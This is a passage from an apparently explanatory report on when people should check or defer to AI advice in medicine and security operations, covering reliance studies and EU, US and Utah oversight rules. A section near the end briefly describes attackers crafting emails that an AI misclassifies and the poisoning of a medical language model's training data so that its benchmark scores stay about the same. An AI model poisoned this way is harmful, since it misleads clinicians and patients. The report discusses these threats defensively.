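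A second reviewer also finds less than the first. In the earlier example of 1,000 reported emails, one analyst spent about 26 hours on the 880 that the AI had called harmless and caught 13 of the 24 attacks among them. A second analyst would have about 750 emails left and, if the two analysts made mistakes independently, would find about six more attacks in 22 hours. That is nearly four hours per attack, compared with two for the first analyst. A team could limit the extra work by requiring a second approval only for accounts or systems where a missed attack would do the most damage. A second AI would cost less than a second analyst, but it can also be misled by false assurances.

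### More alarms and more time

Making the AI raise an alarm on weaker evidence can also reduce missed attacks. The AI then labels fewer attacks "harmless", which leaves fewer for people to catch by questioning it, but the extra false alarms can make people take the alarms less seriously.

In the same example, the AI flagged 96 of the 120 attacks, along with 24 harmless emails. Analysts dismissed 12% of the correct warnings, so they caught about 84 attacks. Suppose a more sensitive setting flagged 114 attacks and 100 harmless emails. If analysts responded as before, they would catch about 100 attacks. But if the extra false alarms made them dismiss 25% of the correct warnings, they would catch only about 86, barely more than with the original setting. A team that changes the setting should therefore measure how many attacks its analysts catch, not just how many the AI flags.

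Setting aside time for review removes time pressure as a cause of missed errors, but it doesn't ensure that people check the right things. The intensive care physicians described earlier let some unsafe doses through even without time pressure. Extra time probably helps most when people have a specific task, such as opening the original log or writing down their own diagnosis.

### Which measures have the best evidence?

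The list below ranks measures by how directly experiments show that they help people resist wrong advice. It leaves out the traffic-light rating described earlier, which has better evidence in physicians than any measure ranked here because its trial included planted errors.

| Rank | Measure | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deciding first, and other forcing designs | People followed wrong advice 48% of the time instead of 64% | The task was choosing food, and similar designs failed in psychiatric decisions |
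| 2 | Reminders when doctor and AI disagree | Physicians' accuracy was 72% instead of 59% | The gain may have come from following good advice |
| 3 | Practice in judging AI answers | Pupils judged answers better two days later | The researchers did not assign pupils at random |
| 4 | A second reader or approver | Calculations from individual miss rates | Both people may make the same mistake |
| 5 | More sensitive alarms, or more review time | Indirect evidence and calculations | Extra alarms may cause fatigue, and people may not use extra time to check |
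| 6 | Reliance drills | A detailed proposal | Hunter and colleagues have not tested their effect |

Warnings and short explanatory texts rank below all of these remedies for overreliance because experiments have found no benefit from them. A hospital that wants to start with something quick could ask doctors to record a diagnosis before they open the AI and to keep that diagnosis out of the prompt. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, answering first added only about a minute per case.

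## When is it right to defer to the AI?

If an AI is more accurate than the person using it, the person will usually do best to follow its advice, even though some of it will be wrong. Experiments on overreliance can make this sensible habit look like a fault. Suppose a doctor is right in 70% of cases and an AI in 95%. If the doctor can't tell which of the AI's answers are wrong, the doctor should accept every answer. A researcher who looked only at the wrong 5% would then find a 100% rate of overreliance, because the doctor had accepted every error.

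Experiments that plant extra errors in an AI's suggestions can exaggerate overreliance. A physician used to accepting suggestions from a tool that is right 95% of the time would score badly in an experiment where half the suggestions are wrong, although the same habit would serve patients well at work.

These experiments still show which errors people miss. But they can't show that people should check more, because people who check more usually reject more good advice too. The useful comparison is between the errors a check prevents and those it introduces.

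### When a human check helps

A review matters mainly when only one of the two, the person or the AI, is right. If both are right, it changes nothing as long as the person keeps the shared answer, and if both are wrong, it rarely helps.

If only the person is right, a review saves the case whenever the person sticks to their answer, and RSR is the share of cases in which they do. If only the AI is right, a review spoils the case whenever the person refuses the correction, which happens in a share of 1 − RAIR. A person reviewing the AI's advice therefore beats the AI alone only when:

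cases only the person gets right × RSR > cases only the AI gets right × (1 − RAIR)

The condition becomes harder to meet as the AI improves. In the earlier 100-case example, the person was right in 70 cases and the AI in 80, and there were 10 cases that only the person got right. If a new version of the AI is right in 95 cases, there might be only two cases that only the person gets right, and 27 that only the AI gets right. Someone who rejected the AI's wrong answers in those two cases would cancel the benefit by also rejecting its right answers in just two of the 27.

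Chanda and colleagues note that the physicians in their dermatology study did no better with the assistant, CORA, than CORA did by itself. They don't apply this condition, but their counts make it possible to do so. There were 48 decisions in which only the physician was right and 171 in which only CORA was. The physicians' review saved 48 × 0.646 = 31 right answers and lost 171 × 0.357 = 61. CORA alone was right in 87.5% of the 736 decisions, and the physicians who reviewed its answers were right in 82.6%. (The physicians also dropped six right answers that CORA shared, which the formula leaves out.)

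The physicians seemed most careful when they saw no citation that supported CORA's answer. Even then, only CORA was right in 50 decisions and only the physician in 25. By being cautious, the physicians missed 33 right answers and saved 23. If they had resisted all the wrong advice in the study, they would have saved 48 right answers, fewer than the 61 they missed by refusing good advice. Underreliance therefore reduced accuracy more than the "false reliance" named in the title of Chanda and colleagues' paper.

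The result is fairly robust to chance. Even if RSR and RAIR were both at the top of their 95% confidence intervals, the review would lose more right answers (49) than it saved (38). It is less certain that CORA would keep its lead on unfamiliar cases. The physicians answered questions from public collections, which may have been in the training data of CORA's language model. When Chanda and colleagues tested CORA with the same model on case reports published after its training, it was right only 62.2% of the time. No physicians took this test. Its questions also required written answers instead of choices from a list, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

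### Physicians with AI against AI alone

Other trials have also found that physicians with an AI did no better than the AI alone. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. As described earlier, GPT-4 alone scored 92%, and physicians who could use it scored only two points higher than those who couldn't. That difference could easily be due to chance (95% CI: −4 to 8 points).

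That 92% probably overstates GPT-4's advantage as a diagnostician. It comes from three runs on the six cases, with a prompt the researchers had refined, while the physicians had to write their own. The scoring also gave points for listing findings for and against each diagnosis. A language model can write a complete list in seconds, but the physicians had about nine minutes for all their work on each case, so part of the gap may reflect how much each side wrote down.

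GPT-4 helped more with decisions about treatment. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians answered open-ended questions about how to manage five patients. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher (95% CI: 2.7 to 10.2) than those without it and spent about two minutes longer on each case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review. They still didn't outperform GPT-4 alone. In the later trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored within two points of the AI but didn't outperform it either.

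*Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) shows more clearly how much harm can come from ignoring good advice. In the study, 50 physicians watched an actor playing a patient with possible heart trouble describe feeling tired and short of breath after a walk. The right response was a full dose of aspirin and a referral to the emergency department, but only 12% of the physicians chose it at first. Another 62% would have arranged a stress test within two or three days, and 26% would have asked the patient to come back in a week.

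The physicians then saw GPT-4's advice and could change their answers. Across four questions about the case, accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among those who had watched a white man play the patient, and from 63% to 80% among those who had watched a Black woman. Much of the gain came from the question about where to send the patient. A physician who refused on principle to follow a chatbot's advice would have delayed urgent care.

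This was only one case, and no group reviewed it a second time without AI. The text given to GPT-4 also described an abnormality in the heart tracing that the physicians had to spot themselves. The researchers think this made little difference, since the patient's risk score would have been in the same category without the abnormality.

### Who is better at the task?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, compared people working with an AI against people alone and the AI alone. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself, by 0.23 (95% CI: 0.07 to 0.39).

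The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination outperformed both, by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54. One group of researchers found both patterns using the same experimental design and an AI that was 73% accurate in each task. People classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always following it.

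Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI. They didn't test this, but it fits the review condition, because such people have more correct answers to keep and may have a higher RSR. Confidence scores and explanations made no significant difference on average.

The experiments varied widely and predate current models, and many used students or online workers. According to Bokov and colleagues, reviews published in 2026 found that clinicians with a language model do better on average than those without one, but the size of the gain varies a good deal and many of the studies have a substantial risk of bias.

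In some tests, AI now diagnoses far more accurately than physicians. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study, published in *Science* in October, that compared the company's diagnostic system with generalist physicians on simulated cases, which they worked through by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

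With a gap like that, a physician's review would have to be very selective to help. If the AI and the physicians made their mistakes independently, only the AI would be right in about 42 of 100 emergency cases, and only the physician in about nine. Physicians with the same RSR as in the dermatology study would need to accept about 86% of the AI's good corrections to match the accuracy of the AI alone, and about 93% on the very hard cases. Physicians in that study accepted 64%. Specialists might need to accept fewer, because they would probably get more of these cases right themselves.

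### Security alerts

There is much less evidence on whether AI is better than security analysts. In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) replayed past incidents, with variations, in dedicated cloud accounts. Their AI agent recognised 97.1% of the 475 alerts that came from attacks and dismissed 73.4% of the 319 false alarms.

For comparison, Begimher and colleagues estimate that second-tier analysts recognise 85% to 90% of attacks and dismiss 70% to 80% of false alarms. The comparison is rough because the estimate comes from records of everyday SOC work, often done under time pressure, and no analysts investigated the same 794 alerts as the agent. The researchers work for Amazon Web Services and were testing their own agent.

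Even when the agent's verdict was correct, its investigation could be incomplete. On the real attacks, it found only 41.9% of the evidence beyond the alert itself that experts thought it should uncover. An analyst who rightly accepts its verdict could still miss a second account the attacker has taken over.

How much human review a security operations centre needs depends partly on what happens to the alerts nobody reviews. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) simulates a system in which some of an AI's alerts go to an analyst and the rest trigger an automatic response. The analyst recognises 90% of the real attacks and wrongly confirms 5% of the false alarms. When the share of alerts the analyst reviewed rose from 12% to 100%, the share of harmless events the system wrongly responded to fell from 12.6% to 0.7%, but the share of attacks it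 stopped also fell, from 97.1% to 88.5%.

The fall in detection follows from the simulation's assumptions, because the analyst sees only what the AI has flagged and can't find the attacks it missed. In the simulation, 2% of events are attacks, so among 10,000 events, full review would let through about 17 more attacks but prevent nearly 1,170 wrong responses. Full review is therefore still worthwhile unless a missed attack does as much harm as about 70 wrong responses. A missed attack could easily do more harm than wrongly locking 70 accounts for an hour, but wrongly disconnecting a hospital's records server even once could be as harmful as an attack.

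### What average accuracy leaves out

The review condition counts every error equally, but some errors do far more harm than others. In the dermatology study, review prevented about half as many errors as it introduced, so it would still have been worthwhile if the errors it prevented were, on average, somewhat more than twice as harmful as those it introduced.

The intensive care experiment supports review more strongly. In the earlier example of 1,000 recommended doses, physicians who behaved as those in the experiment did would stop about 17 of the 20 unsafe doses and 284 of the 980 safe ones. Their review is worth having if letting an unsafe dose through does more than about 17 times as much harm as stopping a safe one. That is easy to believe, because the unsafe doses were extreme, while a physician who stops a safe dose will usually prescribe another reasonable one.

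However, the risk of a grave error is not always a reason to have a person check the AI. A check only helps if the person can catch the error, and when the breast screening readers used the AI, they missed more of the cancers it had missed than they did when working alone. People also make grave errors. The physicians, for example, would have sent the patient with possible heart trouble home for a week.

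Another reason for caution is that test cases are much tidier than real patients. A written case contains facts that someone has already found and judged important. GPT-4 scored 92% on cases that came with the history, examination and test results, but on a ward someone has to collect this information first, and the AI's advice depends on how well they do it. Microsoft's study was more realistic because the AI had to ask for information, but it was still a simulation. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the study did not establish whether patients would do better. Microsoft plans a hospital study.

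An AI can also lose its lead when its developer updates it. In the study of the patient with possible heart trouble, GPT-4 recommended the emergency department throughout the 2023 test period. When the researchers repeated the prompts in May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended a stress test within two or three days instead, the same mistake most of the physicians had made.

People often know things the AI doesn't. The analysts at the university SOC, for instance, recognised connections that students there regularly set up. Most of the medical trials gave the physicians and the AI the same information, so those trials may underestimate what a doctor who has met the patient can add.

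This suggests that before overruling an AI that is usually more accurate, a doctor can check whether they know something it was never told, for instance that the patient stopped taking a medicine last week. If they do, they have a good reason to doubt its advice, and they can also add the missing fact and ask again, preferably without mentioning their own diagnosis. Merely reaching a different conclusion from the same facts is a weaker reason for doubt.

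### When someone wants the AI to be wrong

The review condition can mislead a security team, because attackers can choose cases that the AI gets wrong. Suppose an attacker finds a type of phishing email that the AI always calls harmless. The AI is wrong about all of these emails, so reviewing them can't introduce errors, and it helps whenever an analyst recognises one. But a company that applied the review condition to last year's emails might reasonably decide not to review those the AI calls harmless, and this attacker's emails would then reach employees without anyone checking them.

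Tampering with the model itself is a danger in medicine too. In 2025, Alber and colleagues showed that adding a small amount of medical misinformation to a language model's training text can make its answers more harmful, while its scores on standard medical tests stay about the same. A hospital that deferred to such a model because of its test scores would have no warning of the problem. Its doctors might not notice the false answers either, particularly if those answers concerned a drug they rarely prescribe.

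### Dividing the work

An organisation can apply the review condition separately to each type of case, so it can check some types and not others. In the invented example below, reviewers have an RSR of 65% and a RAIR of 64%, close to the figures for the dermatology physicians.

| Cases | Only the AI is right | Only the person is right | Right answers saved by review | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
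| 900 ordinary | 150 | 20 | 13 | 54 |
| 100 unusual | 10 | 25 | 16 | 4 |

If staff reviewed all 1,000 cases, the organisation would end up with about 28 more errors than the AI makes alone, but if they reviewed only the unusual ones, it would have about 12 fewer. A hospital could find out where its staff improve on the AI's answers by having them answer a sample of cases before they see its advice, and later establishing who was right.

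Researchers have hardly tested this kind of arrangement. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed divided the task between people and the AI in advance. On average, the combination outperformed either alone by 0.22 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a sizeable loss or a large gain. A security team would also have to open some ordinary-looking alerts at random, because an attacker who learns which alerts nobody reads will try to make an attack look like them.

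## What do law and regulators ask of the person who checks the AI?

European and American rules both rely on a person to catch an AI's mistakes. The European Union requires developers of high-risk systems to make human oversight possible. In the United States, some medical software is exempt from federal regulation because a doctor should be able to check the basis for its advice. Neither set of rules specifies how many errors that person must catch.

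### The EU's rules on human oversight

The EU's AI Act reserves many of its strictest requirements for systems that it classes as high-risk. Under the official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that the people who oversee them can:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
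- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely

According to *EU AI Act human oversight*, Article 26 makes the hospital or company that uses the system responsible for the overseers' competence, training, authority and support.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a second person to check the AI's output in remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, but not in other uses, such as cancer diagnosis. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border authorities.

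Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act mentions. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) found no explanation for this in the Act's legislative history. They also argue that the Act's division of responsibility doesn't match the causes of the bias. For example, a developer decides how prominently the software displays its result, but the hospital decides how many scans a radiologist must read in an hour. A developer might also try to meet the awareness requirement with a paragraph in the manual, but such warnings have had little effect in experiments.

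The EU AI Act classifies medical AI as high-risk if EU law treats it as a medical device and requires an outside body to assess it. Most AI that reads scans meets both conditions. The Act also lists software that triages emergency patients as high-risk. A general chatbot that a doctor consults usually falls outside these rules because its developer doesn't sell it for medical use.

SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* lists critical infrastructure among the high-risk areas, so an AI that keeps a power grid running safely could be high-risk. But Recital 55, part of the Act's preamble, excludes components that serve only cybersecurity. Tools that triage alerts or phishing emails therefore mostly fall outside Article 14, even at a power company.

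The duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amending law postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* dates the law's publication to 24 July 2026, nine days before the original deadline. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as emergency triage and critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems on the market by then generally stay exempt until their design changes significantly, so some hospitals may spend years using older software that Article 14 doesn't cover.

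### When American software escapes regulation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals.
2. It displays or analyses medical information.
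3. It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Software that reads mammograms fails the first criterion, even if its output is easy to check. A tool that suggests diagnoses from written notes could meet all four criteria and reach doctors without the FDA reviewing its accuracy.

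Under the fourth criterion, the clinician's check substitutes for the regulator's. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that developers meet this criterion by disclosing the intended patients and the required inputs, and by explaining in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm.

The FDA's 2022 guidance said that software for time-critical decisions failed the third criterion. Under the current version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026), the FDA considers time pressure mainly under the fourth criterion, along with how automated the software is, according to the National Law Review. Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026* attributes this to the agency's view that automation bias is more likely when clinicians don't have time to consider other information.

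The change may make little practical difference. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* quotes an example in which software that predicts a cardiovascular event within 24 hours still counts as a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA still hasn't made clear which decisions are time-critical, and that the guidance doesn't address tools for patients.

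Time pressure is a reasonable warning sign, but its absence doesn't make a check reliable. The intensive care physicians described earlier were under no time pressure, yet they would have let some unsafe doses through. The FDA's criterion depends on whether a clinician could review the basis for a recommendation, but it doesn't require developers to show that clinicians who review it catch the errors.

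### Why a radiologist might defer to AI

Malpractice law can also affect how doctors use AI. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, reported that mock jurors were harsher on radiologists who had disagreed with an AI. The main study behind the article appeared in *NEJM AI* in June 2025, and Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes its design.

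Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to judge lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer. They randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions, one of which didn't mention AI. In the other four, the AI had either found or missed the abnormality, and some participants also learned how often it made mistakes.

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of the brain bleed and lung cancer cases. In the brain bleed case, 56% of participants sided with the patient when there was no AI, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and 73% when the AI had found it. In the lung cancer case, 79% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer.

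Suppose an AI marks 1,000 spots that a radiologist considers harmless, and ten of them are cancer. If the radiologist dismisses all 1,000, ten patients may have a strong legal case. If the radiologist orders a follow-up scan for each, 990 patients get an unnecessary scan, but few of them will sue. Bernstein warns of this kind of defensive medicine, which raises costs and makes patients anxious.

When the AI marks nothing, the radiologist has less reason to keep looking. Searching further takes time, and a radiologist who misses a cancer is in a better legal position if the AI missed it too.

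Mock jurors were more lenient toward doctors when told about the AI's errors. When both the doctor and the AI had missed the bleed, the share siding with the patient fell from half to a third once jurors knew how often the AI's negative results were wrong. Bettelheim reports that disclosing error rates also helped doctors who had disagreed with the AI.

Reading the scan twice may also protect radiologists. In a follow-up with 282 people, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, nearly 75% of mock jurors sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, with AI. According to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, the figure was 52.9% when the radiologist had read it first without AI and then with it. Forming a judgement before seeing the AI's answer may also reduce overreliance, so this legal incentive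 could be useful. But the second reading in the study hadn't prevented the mistake, and a busy radiologist could rush the first just to have it on record.

### Is following bad advice a defence?

Bernstein's first study covers doctors who missed something, not doctors who followed harmful advice. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, tested the second situation. Participants read about a cancer patient who had been harmed by either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy, after the doctor had accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation. They rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7. The averages for the 1,202 American participants were:

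| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

The AI's support made either dose seem 0.42 points more reasonable, even though the patient was harmed in every case. The study also included 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. These physicians rated the nonstandard dose at about 6.1 with the AI's support and 5.3 against its advice. For the standard dose, the difference was smaller and could be due to chance.

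These results suggest that malpractice law may encourage doctors to follow AI, although legal scholars had feared it would discourage them. But the effect is modest, and even the lowest American average is above the middle of the scale. Ratings of a short written case are also a rough guide to what a court would decide after hearing witnesses.

The American Medical Association wants legislation to protect clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. This could remove some of the pressure on doctors to defer to the AI, but it could also weaken their reason to check it. The association's proposal that AI companies disclose performance data seems more clearly useful, because doctors could use the data to decide when to check the AI, and jurors could use it to judge disagreements between doctors and the AI fairly.

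### Utah's acne prescriptions

Under a one-year pilot that began in Utah in October 2026, an AI from the company Nolla Health can prescribe topical acne treatments to adults without an office visit. It chooses from preapproved treatments using facial photographs and clinical information. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions afterwards. Physicians then check only a weekly sample.

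The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes somewhat different checks. In the first stage, two physicians must approve each prescription. Before the second stage begins, the AI's decisions must match physicians' decisions at least 95% of the time, and it must never miss a reason to stop, such as pregnancy. The last stage requires monthly audits of at least 10% of prescriptions.

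What a sample can detect depends on its size. The chance that it contains at least one error is:

1 − (1 − error rate)^(number of prescriptions reviewed)

The table shows how common errors must be for reviewers to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The weekly sample size of 25 is invented.

| Prescriptions reviewed | If reviewers notice every error | If they notice half |
|---|---|---|
| 25 (one week) | 11% | 23% |
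| 100 (first stage) | 3% | 6% |
| 500 (second stage) | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 1,300 (25 a week for a year) | 0.23% | 0.46% |

If the AI made errors in 1% of cases, a weekly sample of 25 cases would contain no errors 78% of the time. If a software update raised the error rate to 5%, the next week's sample would still have a 28% chance of containing no errors. A sample this small may be acceptable for acne creams, where most errors do little harm, but not for drugs that can kill.

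Errors that affect only some patients are even harder to find. For a similar reason, Utah has already changed an earlier pilot in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. The AI could originally move to lighter supervision after 250 prescriptions in total, which might have included very few for some drugs. Now each group of drugs needs its own 250. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board signed a letter urging the state to suspend the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* and the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026). The state let the pilot continue.

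Overreliance could also help the AI pass the 95% agreement test. If physicians see its prescription before forming their own opinion, some may approve it because of automation bias. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations, which is better evidence of accuracy if they made their own decisions before seeing them.

Federal law may also apply. The FDA exempts software that advises professionals and doesn't analyse medical images, but Nolla's AI analyses photographs and prescribes to patients. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether the system needed the FDA's permission before the pilot began.

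### Guidance for security operators

Security agencies have addressed dependence on AI mostly through voluntary guidance. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and agencies in several other countries published joint principles for AI in operational technology, the computers that control equipment such as pumps and power stations. The agencies warn that operators who depend on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, much as Bainbridge described in 1983. They also recommend keeping people involved in important decisions. This advice is more directly useful to plant operators than to analysts who triage alerts.

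### Blame without detection

Requiring a person to oversee an AI can provide someone to blame without making the AI's errors easier to find. Researchers at Johns Hopkins, quoted by Bettelheim, argue that because people see the human operator as in control, "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator". This could happen in Utah's pilot, where every prescription carries a physician's name and licence, even if no physician has looked at it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from disclaiming its own liability, but the physician may still have to answer for an error they had no chance to catch.

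Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, has proposed institutional oversight instead. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* describes this as requiring an organisation to justify and evaluate its use of AI, then submit it for democratic review and approval.

Supporters of a duty to oversee AI can reply that the duty gives people a reason to demand what they need to oversee it properly. A radiologist who might be sued has good reason to ask for more time and for the software's error rates, and the AI Act will give that request some legal backing. If no specific person is responsible for checking the AI's output, it might not be checked at all.

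But this reply works only if the person can catch the AI's errors, and regulators could require evidence of that. Before approving software that reads mammograms, they could ask how often readers using it still find the cancers it misses. The British readers in the earlier experiment found far fewer of these cancers with the AI than without it. Regulators could weigh a loss like that against the extra cancers the software helps readers find.
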